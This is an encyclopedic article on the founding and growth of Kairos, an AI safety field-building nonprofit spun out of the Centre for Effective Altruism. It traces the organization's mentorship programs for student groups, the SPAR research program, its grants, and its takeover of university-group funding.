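# Kairos: how an AI safety organization for university groups was founded and grew

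## Why the Centre for Effective Altruism created a separate organization

Kairos is a nonprofit that helps people early in their careers move into AI safety, which aims to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It began inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups for effective altruism, a movement of people trying to do the most good with their time and money. CEA hired Agustín Covarrubias to expand its support for student AI safety clubs and then to move that work into a separate organization. The project became independent in mid-2024 under Covarrubias and Neav Topaz, who announced it as Kairos that October. Nearly all public information about its origins comes from CEA's staff or Covarrubias, who wanted the split.

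### Student groups and field-building

An AI safety university group is a student club about the risks of advanced AI. Its main activity is an introductory reading course, which organizers call a fellowship, in which students meet for six to eight weeks, usually once a week, to discuss why powerful AI systems might be dangerous and what researchers and governments could do about it. Many groups take their syllabus from AI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum from the training organization BlueDot Impact. Groups also hold talks, socials and reading groups for research papers, and share job openings with members. Some run research projects too. *AI safety university organizing* (2024), in which the organizers of 13 groups pooled their experience, reports mixed results at best from these projects. The paper, which Covarrubias co-wrote, puts the number of groups at about 70, up from almost none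 a few years before. Many had split off from effective altruism clubs on the same campus.

Running these clubs and helping the students who run them are both forms of field-building, which means bringing people, money and institutions into a field rather than doing its research. CEA's case for field-building at universities predates its interest in AI safety clubs. Pijpers, McCurdy and McKinnon (2023) pointed out in *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* that students are still deciding what to do with their lives and have time to explore. In-person friendships also make people more likely to act on an idea, and universities have already selected for talent.

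Jessica McCurdy, who runs CEA's Groups team, described an unpublished survey in *Rekindling the Fire*, a talk to effective altruists (McCurdy, 2024). Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had asked people in careers it considered high-impact to name the four things that mattered most to their path, and university groups topped the list. This is some evidence that the groups influence careers, but Open Philanthropy asked only people who had already ended up in such careers, and many of the groups they named were effective altruism groups. The survey is therefore little help in estimating how many members of a typical AI safety club enter the field.

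### How CEA came to support AI safety organizers

By 2023, CEA's university team ran one program for students starting an effective altruism group and another, the Organizer Support Program (OSP), for students running an existing one. OSP gave each organizer workshops, planning templates and three weeks of regular meetings with an experienced mentor before the semester, and the mentoring continued through the semester for most of them. It paid no stipend. The autumn 2023 round had 68 participants from 52 groups. Pijpers and colleagues wrote that September that they had admitted a few AI safety groups to see whether the program helped them, and that they were thinking about a separate track. A footnote said they were aware of "branding considerations" around CEA supporting such groups.

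People who did this work disagreed about how much of it should move to AI safety. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had run Stanford's effective altruism group and then helped set up an AI safety group at MIT, argued in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023) that the newer AI safety groups were doing better ("CB" stands for community building). With similar publicity, AI safety programs at MIT drew about five times as many applications as effective altruism programs. They also attracted around two dozen students with olympiad medals, competition prizes or serious research experience, while such students rarely came to the effective altruism group. Graduate students and professors also took more interest in AI safety. This early evidence comes from a few elite universities in a year when AI was constantly in the news, and Jeyapragasan conceded that the groups were too young for anyone to know whether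 the interest would last.

McCurdy (2023), *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?*, is a companion piece with more doubts. The successful AI safety groups were about a year old, and they might be hard to copy because they were at top universities and had very able organizers and a lot of resources. McCurdy also worried that they could draw students into making AI more capable instead of safer. A social club for undergraduates seemed a doubtful format too. If the field was short of theorists, a global talent search seemed the way to find them, and if it was short of senior researchers, PhD programs did. McCurdy thought the Harvard and MIT groups might have a better model, closer to a research program. If that was right, AI safety organizers needed different advice from what CEA usually gave.

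CEA ran a pilot, "OSP AI Safety", for two semesters. According to CEA's *Launch and grow your university group* (2024), organizers could join only by invitation, and CEA designed the pilot with help from experienced AI safety organizers. In October 2024, CEA wrote that it had started the pilot in response to demand and had seen "promising initial results", but it didn't say what they were. The closest available figure comes from a survey partway through the autumn 2023 round of OSP, in which 43 participants, most of whom were probably running effective altruism groups, rated their mentors 9.44 out of 10 on average.

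Retreats were the other form of support. In May 2023 CEA held a summit for experienced organizers before a conference in London. Attendees rated their likelihood of recommending it at a lukewarm 7.68 out of 10, but the team credited it with prompting a workshop for AI safety organizers. *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) also mentions OASIS, a small retreat in Berkeley in February 2023, run by the research center Constellation, where leading AI safety organizers planned their semester. In January 2024 CEA held a three-day retreat near Oxford for 37 student organizers.

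### The plan of December 2023

Covarrubias wrote the planning document, dated December 20, 2023, for a new post at CEA, the AI Safety University Group Support Lead. The lead would incubate a project and spin it out of CEA within about six months. The project would support groups but not fund them, a limit that Kairos later dropped.

Covarrubias thought the gap was in the early part of the talent pipeline, where university groups, workshops and research fellowships bring in people who are interested in AI safety but do not yet work in it. Dozens of groups and organizations were active there, addressing needs as they noticed them, but no one coordinated the overall effort or specialized in supporting the student groups. CEA had ended up supporting them because nobody else was doing it.

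The primary role was therefore to build infrastructure for groups. Covarrubias wanted AI safety organizers to have everything that CEA already offered effective altruism organizers, a goal Covarrubias called "feature parity", a term from software. Some of the work would be copying what CEA had, but the rest would have to be new because AI safety groups needed technical training for their members and a different way of talking to the public, and advice in the field went out of date quickly. Covarrubias proposed to find out what worked by testing ideas with established groups.

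The secondary role was coordination across the pipeline, from student clubs to established labs. Someone would look for shortages, such as too little specialized career advice or too few people with information security backgrounds, and start projects to fix them. Covarrubias gave this role less emphasis after talking to Constellation and to MATS, a research training program. Several organizations were already coordinating reasonably well, leaving a modest need for established university groups to share materials with each other.

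Much of the document lists projects with their rough costs. The most straightforward was a resource center for new organizers, modeled on the one CEA kept for effective altruism groups. Covarrubias thought one person working a little under a third of full time could build a minimal version in about two months by combining existing guides with adapted CEA material. CEA hosted an early version, partly adapted from articles by Nikola Jurković, who had written a guide to running AI safety groups. Another proposal was to model the cost-effectiveness of outreach to professors and graduate students, since Covarrubias suspected that existing models missed how student groups influence people beyond their members.

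The largest item was the Fieldbuilder Support Program (FSP), the mentorship program that would replace the OSP pilot. Covarrubias expected the new organization to be out of CEA by the time the first round ran, so it would have to find and choose applicants, match them with mentors and check on their progress, as CEA's staff did for OSP. It would also need its own mentors, some of whom Covarrubias hoped to bring over from OSP. The hardest change was in marketing, because the program would have to reach students with no connection to effective altruism or an existing AI safety club.

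That is also why the plan called for a separate public identity, with its own name, logo and website. Covarrubias called this a key step in leaving CEA, but was less sure how much it mattered for recruitment. If good organizers came mostly from effective altruism circles, the effort would be better spent on relationships with other organizations. The plan set aside the first month for building relationships with the groups at Harvard, Stanford and MIT. Within three months, the project should have the backing of MATS and the London research center LISA, and a good understanding with Open Philanthropy. Within six, it should have contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

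### The reasons for leaving

Most of the reasons for a separate organization were recorded before the split. The oldest is the need for specialized support, which appears throughout the December plan. CEA repeated it in April 2024, when it advertised for a second co-founder. CEA said its programs had largely met its own goals, but AI safety groups could use help that was "more ambitious, specialized, and consistent". This need alone did not require a new organization. CEA could have hired more people and kept them, and in September 2023 its university team was still weighing whether to build AI safety programs in-house or help others do so.

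In the same advertisement, CEA expressed doubt about its own methods. AI safety groups had mostly copied effective altruism groups, and CEA wrote that it had "early evidence" that not everything carried over, but it did not describe that evidence. Judging by the two essays of June 2023, it may have meant that AI safety groups attracted different students and perhaps needed to be closer to research programs. This too is more a reason to experiment than to create a separate organization.

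Only the argument about audience calls for separation. CEA wrote that AI safety groups have no inherent link to effective altruism, and that a project outside CEA could recruit organizers who would never apply to a program with that name on it. Covarrubias had made the same point in December, noting that OSP's public image was still heavily tied to effective altruism groups. Later evidence from organizers gives the argument some support. At a workshop in August 2024, around 15 organizers voted on claims about running a group, and they rejected by 9 to 3.5 the claim that it was fine to co-host socials with the campus effective altruism club. Some thought the association put off students who were curious about AI, while others valued having the two clubs close together, particularly where they shared organizers. *AI safety university organizing* lists how separate the two should generally be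 as uncertain.

CEA gave one more reason only afterwards, in its October 2024 review, which described the spin-off as part of an effort "to remain focused on principles-first EA groups", meaning groups that teach effective altruism's way of comparing problems and do not commit to a single cause. By then this was the declared policy of CEA's new chief executive, Zach Robinson, who wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024) that "cause-specific work won't be CEA's main focus". Robinson's arrival in mid-February 2024 cannot explain the original decision, because the December plan already had the project leaving within six months. The policy may still have contributed, because Robinson presented it as a continuation of what CEA had long done. But neither the December plan nor the April advertisement gives it as a reason, and Robinson still expected AI safety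 to get more of CEA's attention than any other single cause.

### The search for a second co-founder

CEA published the advertisement on April 8, 2024, and took expressions of interest until April 19. It now expected the spin-off within four months, a month or two later than Covarrubias had planned. The new organization was to set up its basic infrastructure in less than six months, and the second founder would help decide what else it did. CEA wanted someone who could work with little direction, and considered experience running operations or field-building programs a plus. The job was remote and preferably full-time. CEA slightly preferred people in the United States, where most of the groups were.

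CEA could not promise that anyone would fund the project, and expected to know by mid-July. It therefore asked candidates to agree, within the next two to three months, to stay for at least six months if the funding came through, with no obligation otherwise. Until late July, CEA would pay for any work done, probably at $50 to $80 an hour for someone based in the US. Candidates could also work on contract first, for instance by running a pilot program, to see whether they and Covarrubias were a good fit. Apart from that initial contracting, the job was outside CEA from the start.

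CEA opened student applications for the first round of FSP in May, before the funding decision. The deadline was June 24, about three weeks before CEA expected to learn whether the organization meant to run the program would be funded.

CEA also left the project's legal form open, mentioning two options without stating a preference. The project could become a standalone organization with its own registration and accounts, or it could use fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing nonprofit holds and spends money for a project that has no legal entity of its own. Sponsorship is quicker to set up and leaves the founders with less administration, but it makes them dependent on the host.

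## The founders, the first program and the launch

### Covarrubias and Topaz

Topaz, the second co-founder, shares the title of co-director with Covarrubias, who is also chief executive.

Before CEA, Covarrubias was a software engineer on the Worldview Investigations Team at Rethink Priorities, a research organization with close ties to effective altruism. The work included modeling cost-effectiveness, which Covarrubias cited in the December 2023 plan as a reason to think better models of field-building were feasible. Covarrubias was also still a student, and nearly two years after Kairos left CEA mentioned a last semester of computer science engineering at UC Chile in *What I’m currently up to* (Covarrubias, 2026).

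Topaz's earlier career is mostly undocumented. Topaz's profile on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism, lists Boston as a location and up to five years of work experience, but no employer before Kairos. The account dates from June 2024, two months after CEA stopped taking expressions of interest in the co-founder post. Topaz had attended effective altruism conferences and local group meetings, received coaching from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, and completed an online version of the AI safety course that many student clubs teach. In October 2025 Kairos told job applicants that they would work with people from METR (which evaluates AI models), Open Philanthropy, Rethink Priorities and CEA, without saying who had worked where. Covarrubias had worked at the last two. The other two could be past employers of Topaz or of someone who joined later.

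### How the Fieldbuilder Support Program worked

FSP ran from 2024 until July 2025, when Kairos replaced it with the Pathfinder Fellowship. It was entirely online and kept OSP's basic design.

According to CEA's *Fieldbuilder Support Program (FSP)*, first-round applicants didn't have to be experts, but they had to understand AI safety well enough to explain the basic ideas to others. Anyone starting a club from scratch needed a partner, and both had to be willing to spend at least five to seven hours a week on it. However, because a few people had run clubs successfully on their own, CEA encouraged solo organizers to apply and keep looking for a co-organizer. For the second round, Covarrubias and Topaz explained in *Introducing Kairos* (2024) that every interested organizer had to apply separately, even if others from the same club were applying.

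Kairos then matched each student with a mentor, normally someone who had already run an AI safety group. Experience with an effective altruism group also counted, and Kairos was prepared to waive the requirement for people with an equivalent background. Kairos paid its mentors and recruited them through a separate application, *Apply for FSP Spring '25! (For mentors)*, which took 30 to 45 minutes and included recording answers to two short questions. It decided most applications without a call. New mentors attended one online training session.

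Three weeks of planning followed. According to Kairos's *Apply to mentor AI safety groups*, mentor and student met for an hour each week. They worked through a planning document for the coming semester, and the mentor commented on the student's ideas and helped with the club's current problems. After the second meeting, Kairos's staff checked in with the mentor. They expected mentors to report accurately on how each club was doing, so the calls also let a very small staff keep track of dozens of clubs.

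After the three weeks, students could keep their mentor for the rest of the semester, with meetings that Kairos described as "bi-monthly". In a semester of about four months, this presumably meant twice a month, or perhaps ten conversations in all. Participants also got workshops, a Slack community and access to the organizers' resource center, which by then held dozens of articles, according to Kairos' *Fieldbuilder Support Program (FSP)*.

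More than 80% of the students in the autumn 2024 round kept their mentors all semester. CEA had told applicants from the start that most of them would probably get semester-long mentoring, which weakens this figure as evidence of satisfaction. The testimonials that Kairos later published are more positive. In one, on the Pathfinder program's website, an organizer at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil guessed that the club would not have existed without the program, or would have been about five times less impactful. Kairos selected the testimonials, and neither it nor CEA published a comparison with clubs that had no mentor.

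CEA called the autumn 2024 round of FSP the first that the new organization ran independently. The round took 35 organizers from 31 groups across every populated continent, so most groups sent only one person. In the same semester, CEA's own program, from which FSP had come, took 97 organizers from 66 effective altruism groups. FSP therefore had about a third as many organizers.

In 2026 Kairos gave a lower starting figure, writing that its program for student groups had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. The figure of 15 may refer to the pilot inside CEA, or Kairos may have counted differently. CEA's figure of 35 dates from the autumn of the round itself and is the better starting point for measuring Kairos's growth as an independent organization. From that starting point, the program grew roughly threefold rather than nearly sevenfold.

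### What organizers thought worked

During the first round of FSP, Covarrubias also collected organizers' views on how to run a club. The result was the paper on thirteen groups, which Covarrubias and a co-author posting as "Ovic" published on October 2, 2024, three weeks before Kairos launched.

In June, 13 current and prospective organizers from nine universities met online to discuss what AI safety groups were for and how to share what they knew. They considered writing a joint guide but decided that each university should first write its own retrospective, so that the groups would not just repeat one another's opinions. The authors asked organizers at 11 universities for about two pages each, received documents from seven, and drew up 21 claims from them about running a group. At the August workshop, OASIS 3.0, organizers voted on these claims and discussed eight, mainly those that most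 people wanted to argue about. The paper gave each of its conclusions a confidence label.

The organizers voted 9 to 2 that students should do the reading during the weekly session, because many didn't do it at home. A large share of groups, perhaps most, still assigned it as homework. By the same margin, the organizers favored accepting fewer than half of the applicants to an introductory course if enough people applied. Almost all thought advertising should openly mention catastrophic risk, but they voted 8 to 3.5 against the claim that outreach should be as truthful as possible, including about how pessimistic the organizers were.

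The organizers were more divided over whom to admit. They voted 9 to 3 against the claim that clubs should choose students for talent over motivation, and everyone wanted to discuss it. After the discussion, the authors still rated the question as uncertain, since some clubs had begun to require a machine learning course and others admitted almost anyone. Most organizers found graduate students hard to attract. Some suggested offering them teaching or research mentoring roles, much like the model McCurdy had seen in the Harvard and MIT groups a year earlier.

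The organizers voted 7 to 5 that research projects were a good next step after the introductory course. They also agreed that clubs should generally send members to outside programs, such as SPAR and MATS, and spend their own time on activities that can only happen on campus. This is an argument for having one research program serve many clubs, and Kairos was about to take charge of such a program.

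These conclusions are opinions, which the paper describes as rough early guesses, and no one measured whether clubs that followed the advice sent more people into the field. The participants were active organizers, several at leading groups, so the paper offers little evidence about why clubs fail. Organizers were very confident that what worked depended heavily on the campus. Selectivity, for example, could attract students at one university and put them off at another. If they are right, a mentor who knows the particular club should be more useful than a general handbook, which supports FSP's design.

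### The launch and the founding date

Covarrubias and Topaz announced Kairos on the EA Forum on October 25, 2024. They described it as a field-building organization "focused on strengthening the early career talent pipeline". It would be the new home of two existing programs, FSP and SPAR. FSP was entering its second round. SPAR, a part-time remote program in which experienced researchers supervise three-month projects, was already in its fifth. They also planned smaller programs for AI safety groups but did not describe them.

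The name is an ancient Greek word for the critical moment, or the right moment to act. Nicholas Marsh suggested it.

The organization's purpose had widened since the spring. In April, CEA had called strengthening "the ecosystem of AI safety groups" one of the most promising forms of field-building. The October announcement made almost the same claim about "the infrastructure for AI safety talent". Student groups were only one of the organization's two lines of work by the time it had a public name. The announcement does not explain the change, but it fits the secondary role in Covarrubias's plan, which was to coordinate across the whole talent pipeline.

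Kairos later dated its founding to several months before the announcement. Covarrubias places the spin-off from CEA in mid-2024, and Kairos wrote "founded mid-2024" in its 2026 announcement. Records from 2024 support this. When CEA opened applications for FSP on May 25, it wrote that the spin-off was near, and it credits the new organization with running the autumn round. The project seems to have left CEA in the summer and worked for a few months without a public name. In October 2025 Kairos referred to "just one year since our founding", which either counts from the announcement or rounds down.

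### Legal form and first grants

Kairos's launch announcement, job advertisements and 2026 funding announcement give no date of incorporation and name no fiscal sponsor, so it is unclear whether Kairos first registered as an organization or worked under a sponsor. Idealist, a jobs site for nonprofits, lists it as Kairos Project, with an address in San Francisco. The claim that Kairos is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, comes from a comment under the 2026 announcement by someone who runs a student group and does not work for Kairos. The claim is probably right, but the comment is weak evidence for it and doesn't establish when Kairos gained the status.

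The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that provides administrative help to projects on catastrophic risk, is a fiscal sponsor for student groups in the Pathfinder program, which began in 2025. Pathfinder's website does not describe BERI as a sponsor of Kairos itself.

The first known grant was for $886,285. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, records that Open Philanthropy recommended it for "the Kairos Project", to improve the AI safety talent pipeline through advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship programs for AI safety groups. This stated purpose is close to what CEA had advertised in April and does not include supervised research, so Open Philanthropy seems to have made the grant for the work with student clubs and not for SPAR.

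Good Ventures gives no date for the grant. It is usually dated to October 2024, the month of the launch, but CEA was due to stop paying the second co-founder in late July. If October is right, the grant could have been decided earlier and only paid or published that month. If it was not decided earlier, the founders must have had other income for about three months.

Kairos probably received a second grant as well. Good Ventures also records $195,000 for "Kairos" as general support, which the recipient can spend as it sees fit, and listings date this grant to June 2025. The grant description has the recipient "helping society navigate the transition to transformative AI", which is nearly the wording of the mission statement on the Pathfinder website and good evidence that it is the same organization. Two details fit less well. The recipient's work includes conducting research, whereas Kairos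 mainly arranges for others to do it, and Open Philanthropy filed the grant under risks from advanced AI instead of the capacity-building heading it had used for the first.

The name Kairos causes mix-ups with other organizations. The Packard Foundation's *The Kairos Project CIC* (2025) describes a 2025 grant of $50,000 that paid for coaching for the foundation's partners in Chile. The recipient is a different organization with no stated connection to AI safety, although Covarrubias's university is also in Chile.

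If both Open Philanthropy grants went to Kairos, it received about $1.08 million from them. More than that must have passed through its programs, because by October 2025 Kairos reported more than $1.4 million in grants to student groups alone.

### Hiring a third employee

On March 12, 2025, Kairos advertised for its third employee, counting the two founders. By then, Covarrubias and Topaz were running the OASIS workshops and a research program with more than 150 participants and over 40 mentors, and supporting a network of about 50 university groups.

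Kairos offered the post as either Head of Operations or Founding Generalist, depending mainly on the candidate's seniority and interest in strategy. The duties covered almost everything the organization did. The new employee would help run SPAR and FSP, recruit participants and screen their applications, book venues and caterers, and perhaps manage staff later. Much of the job was building systems to handle applications, track participants and run surveys. Kairos had three people and hundreds of participants, so it could grow only if each additional participant took very little staff time.

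The salary was $80,000 to $130,000, plus a 10% pension contribution. The job was remote, with a few trips a year to conferences, usually in the United States, and the option of a desk in an AI safety office in Berkeley, London or Boston. Candidates who passed a short screening did a trial task of one to three hours, then had an interview with both founders and a paid work trial of up to a week.

Kairos expected to take on new projects, and it told applicants to assume that their priorities in 2026 would differ from those in 2025. The job title and pay were also negotiable for a strong candidate.

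Kairos hoped to have someone in place by early June. In October 2025 it was advertising for a Founding Generalist again, now at $90,000 to $150,000. Kairos later wrote that it had only three people in January 2026, so the two hiring rounds had added at most one person to the founders by then, while the programs kept growing.

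## How SPAR began and came to Kairos

SPAR, the second program in the October 2024 announcement, was older than Kairos and soon had several times as many participants as FSP. Students at Berkeley started it in early 2023, and two other sets of organizers ran it before Kairos did.

### How a round works

A round starts with each mentor proposing a project that a small team could finish in three months of part-time work. SPAR's staff then decide which proposals to accept. For the spring 2026 round, SPAR normally wanted mentors with at least the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS participant. Senior researchers could propose anything within the program's scope, while junior graduate students had to stay close to research they were already doing. A mentor who finds no suitable applicant can drop the project.

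SPAR then publishes the list, and applicants apply to as many projects as they like. They fill in one general form and answer separate questions for each project. The mentors decide whom to interview, whom to accept, and how many people to take. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant for the fall 2025 round reports spending eight hours on the application and one on interviews, and getting an offer.

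Demand varies widely between SPAR projects. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, one project in the fall 2025 round drew 249 applications and another drew five. People who applied to one or two projects had a 13% chance of joining any team, compared with 20% for those who applied to three to five and 33% for those who applied to six to ten. SPAR gives these figures to encourage people to apply widely. Applying to more projects does seem to help, but with diminishing returns, since the success rate per application works out to roughly 9% in the first group and 5% in the last.

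Mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week and mentors spend 2 to 10 hours supervising them, all online. On an earlier version of its website, SPAR told mentees to expect a weekly team meeting and a mentor meeting every week or two. Teams can apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other research costs. They must write a midterm and a final report, according to *Mentor*, a recruiting notice from mid-2025. The round ends with Demo Day, an online conference where teams present posters and give short talks to AI safety organizations, and the best win prizes. Many teams keep working together afterwards. SPAR tells applicants that most projects lead to a paper or preprint with mentees as co-authors, but gives no count.

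### The student-run years

The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students organized the first round in spring 2023. The campus club had started its own reading group only the previous fall. It took the name and much of the material from the Supervised Program in Alignment Research, which Stanford's AI safety club was already running.

SPAR's Berkeley organizers explained in their account of that round why they wanted something larger than a campus project. Introductory courses had spread to many universities, but strong students who finished one had no obvious next step. Clubs that tried to offer research didn't have enough organizer time or people able to supervise. A single program for many universities could centralize administration and give mentors a better pool of applicants. The Berkeley students also thought the field was wasting potential mentors, because MATS relied mostly on established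 researchers when a graduate student with a well-developed idea could supervise undergraduates perfectly well.

A few weeks before the semester, the club wrote to AI safety researchers around San Francisco. Twelve proposed projects, including researchers from Anthropic and the AI safety lab Redwood Research. The club received 34 applications from Berkeley students and 62 from elsewhere. Mentors accepted 38 people, 17 from Berkeley (half of those who applied) and 21 from elsewhere (about a third). The organizers acknowledged that Berkeley students had an advantage because mentors saw their applications first. Most projects required solid experience with deep learning or reinforcement learning, but not with AI safety. Participants who had never studied AI safety had to take the club's course alongside their project.

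The organizers acknowledged that most of the work fell on one person, partly because they failed to delegate and partly because much of it was urgent email between applicants and mentors. They had started preparing only about a month before the semester, and one of them had expected three to five projects rather than a dozen. Berkeley students had about a week to apply. The club didn't apply for funding because time was short and it had heard that similar student programs had failed to get any, so it had no money for the program and couldn't promptly reimburse participants for computing.

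An earlier start and some paid staff could fix most of this. The organizers also regretted spending little time on the projects once the semester was under way, which was harder to fix. Unlike the organizers of a similar program at Oxford, they didn't help assign tasks, so they were less able to notice when a project was going off track. But leaving projects to the mentors also made the program cheap to run, and later organizers kept that arrangement.

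In fall 2023, the Berkeley club ran SPAR jointly with clubs at Georgia Tech and Stanford, and students anywhere could apply. SPAR took applications in two waves, one for campuses on semesters and one for those on quarters, like Stanford. The first wave had 18 projects, according to Gaurav Sett, who announced the second. Nearly all were in alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend, and the organizers hoped for more projects on governance and engineering. They opened another round that winter, with projects running from February 2024 until at least mid-May.

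### The 2024 team, its grant and the handover

By May 2024 the campus clubs no longer ran SPAR. Lauren M (2024) wrote in *Announcing SPAR Summer 2024!* that a small team "outside the university organizing ecosystem" was now running the program and opening it to non-students. The post doesn't name the team or explain why the clubs stopped running it. The summer round lasted from June 14 to September 10 and had separate lists of technical and governance projects.

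The only known grant to SPAR from this period came from Open Philanthropy, and its size is uncertain. Open Philanthropy's own page listed it as $189,350 for "matching aspiring researchers with mentors for AI safety research projects". Good Ventures describes the grant in the same words but lists it as $13,300. Longterm Wiki's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*, which reproduces the funder's records, also has the lower figure. It dates the grant to August 2024 and includes a note that the amount changed in September 2025. None of the three sources gives a reason for the change. The lower figure is better to cite because it is more recent, but it is still unclear how much money the team had in 2024.

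Two months after the date of that grant, Covarrubias and Topaz announced that Kairos was SPAR's new home. Their count of five rounds probably includes the one they were about to organize, since only four earlier ones are on record (spring and fall 2023, spring and summer 2024). Covarrubias, posting as agucova (2024), confirmed in *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* on November 5 that Kairos would run SPAR starting with the spring 2025 round. That round was to last from February 10 to May 17, and Kairos offered to pay for computing.

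Covarrubias and Topaz did not say why the earlier team handed SPAR over, and the summer team does not seem to have published a reason. Kairos probably wanted the program because it suited both Covarrubias's interest in the whole talent pipeline and the organizers' preference for sending club members to outside research programs.

### Growth under Kairos

Kairos's first round offered applicants 46 projects, according to SPAR. More than 160 people took part. Shortly before Demo Day on May 11, 2025, SPAR expected teams to present more than 40 projects. This forecast suggests that few projects had failed, but it was not a count of finished work.

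For fall 2025, SPAR advertised more than 80 projects, over 30 of them on AI policy, and expected to accept more than 200 mentees. Kairos later reported 80 projects and 309 mentees in 55 countries, or almost four mentees per project.

The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. SPAR put the increase at about 50%, although going from 80 to 130 would be more than 60%, and wrote that it had not lowered its bar for mentors. The largest categories were alignment and related technical work, with about 58 projects, and policy and governance, with about 45. The round also included 11 biosecurity projects, the first SPAR had accepted. All the categories together add up to 166, so some projects appear in more than one. SPAR did not say in advance how many mentees it expected. Kairos' 2026 job advertisement *Head of SPAR* lists more than 400 mentees and more than 130 mentors per round, which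 probably describes this one.

The fall 2026 round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept "well over 500 mentees". If it accepted about 500, roughly one applicant in twelve got a place, compared with about one in six in the spring and two in five in the first Berkeley round. These rates probably overstate how much more selective the program became, because Kairos thought many of the new applications were weaker. It also saw more good applications, but their number rose more slowly than the total.

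Kairos also wrote that SPAR had quintupled since it took over. An intake of 500 would be roughly triple the 160 people in Kairos's own first round. Fivefold growth would mean starting from about 100 participants, perhaps in the last round before the handover, for which there is no published figure. All of these numbers count people entering the program. Kairos and SPAR have not published comparable figures over time for how many stayed for the full three months.

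### What the small staff could not do

When the spring 2026 round began, Kairos had three employees or had only recently grown past three, and they also had other programs to run. In October 2025, when SPAR had more than 300 mentees, Kairos was looking for one part-time contractor for the program, at $25 to $45 an hour.

This was possible because every new project came with a mentor who chose the team and directed the research. The staff recruited and vetted the mentors, publicized the projects, handled money and paperwork, and organized Demo Day. Doubling the number of projects made that work harder but did not double it. The program was online, so it needed no housing or office space. Kairos described its lean team as "a feature, not a bug" and stayed small by choice.

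By the middle of 2026 Kairos had changed its mind about SPAR, and it told applicants for the head of SPAR post that the program had "outgrown the bandwidth currently available to it". The new head would be accountable for the whole round and would hire research managers, who would work more closely with the projects. Kairos advertised separately for a research manager, and DailyRemote's *SPAR Research Manager* listing describes the job as supporting both mentors and mentees.

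Those jobs address the weakness that the Berkeley students had noticed three years earlier. SPAR now requires regular written reports, which should show when a team has stopped working. The reports are less likely to show that the research question is poor or that the mentor has lost interest, because the mentees write them, and mentees may be new to research and may depend on the mentor for a reference. Someone has to talk to the team to find those problems, and a handful of employees could not do that often for 130 projects.

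Newer mentors probably felt this most. SPAR had always accepted graduate students as mentors, which is how it found enough supervisors to grow, and some of them probably had little experience running a team. Kairos said it would assign research managers to support less experienced mentors and would follow up better with mentees. It also planned to put less effort into keeping computing costs down. Kairos did not say how many projects had suffered from these problems, so it is hard to tell whether the model had been failing or only had room for improvement.

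Mentees also went unpaid. SPAR's earlier website said the organizers were looking for ways to fund participants, but the program still paid them nothing in fall 2025. Three months at 5 to 20 hours a week is roughly 65 to 260 hours of unpaid work. SPAR defends this by saying that part-time, remote research suits people who have a job or a degree to finish. That is true at five hours a week, but a 20-hour commitment favors people who can afford to give up paid work.

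In 2026 Kairos listed changes that a new head of SPAR might make, including a third round each year and stipends for mentors, mentees or both. SPAR had run at least two rounds in 2024, before Kairos took over, and Kairos had kept to two a year. In January 2026 *Kairos's Quick takes* (Kairos, 2026) encouraged late applicants by warning that there would probably not be another round until the fall. Stipends would be a bigger departure from the low-cost model than a third round. Paying 500 mentees even $1,000 each would cost $500,000 a round, more than half of the first grant that Kairos is known to have received.

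## From mentoring student groups to funding them, and the growth that followed

For its first year, Kairos gave student organizers advice but no money, as Covarrubias had planned in 2023. That changed on July 22, 2025, when Open Philanthropy closed its funding program for university groups and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. Over the next year or so, Kairos also took on a series of workshops and started a residency, and Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving, committed $50 million to it.

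### Why Open Philanthropy handed over the groups

Open Philanthropy had been funding student groups through its University Organizer Fellowship. It said it likes to move small grant programs to other organizations when it can, and it had already handed the funding of effective altruism groups to CEA. It had seen no obvious organization to take on the AI safety groups until Kairos, which in its view had a strong team and a solid record of supporting organizers. It also thought organizers needed more active help than it had given them. It still considered student groups extremely valuable and worth funding.

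Kairos's main known funder praised a record of about two rounds of FSP without giving any results from them. The funder probably knew more about those rounds than outsiders did, but it also had a stake in their success. The handover gave a very small organization a lot of influence. The people who trained the organizers now also decided which clubs got money, and a club they rejected no longer had its most obvious alternative source of funding.

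### How Pathfinder funds a new group

Kairos combined the funding with FSP's mentorship in the Pathfinder Fellowship, as Covarrubias and Topaz announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025). A student who wants to start a club on a campus without one first fills in an application, which Pathfinder expected to take about an hour for the fall 2026 round. The application has introductory questions, written answers and a recording of the student answering two short questions. Kairos set the bar for applicants at about the level Open Philanthropy had used, with slightly different criteria.

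If Kairos accepts the student, it assigns a mentor and gives the club $500 to get started. The mentor then helps the student draft a budget for things like event food, room bookings and merchandise. Kairos bases the longer-term funding on this budget. BERI, the fiscal sponsor for clubs without a legal entity, pays out the money through a card with a spending cap. Under the old program, the money went to organizers' own bank accounts, which complicated their taxes. Kairos expected the card to be quicker and to make spending easier to track.

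Drafting the budget with a mentor helps students because the mentor has run a club and knows what one costs. But students may also be less frank with their mentor about a struggling club, because the mentor now helps shape their request for money.

Experienced organizers who don't need a mentor and groups in exceptional circumstances can apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant at any time of year. These grants cover a club's general budget or a single activity, such as a hackathon. Kairos kept funding at roughly Open Philanthropy's levels. The only organizers it offered to pay for their time were some graduate students, whom BERI might hire as contractors or employees.

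According to Kairos, the fall 2025 round of FSP had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, nearly twice as many fellows as the first round a year earlier. By October, Kairos counted nearly 100 groups in the wider network. That month it also reported a total of $1.4 million in grants, which would average about $14,000 per group, though some surely got much more than others. Kairos had been funding groups for only three months by then, so the total may include money promised but not yet paid.

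### The Global Challenges Project

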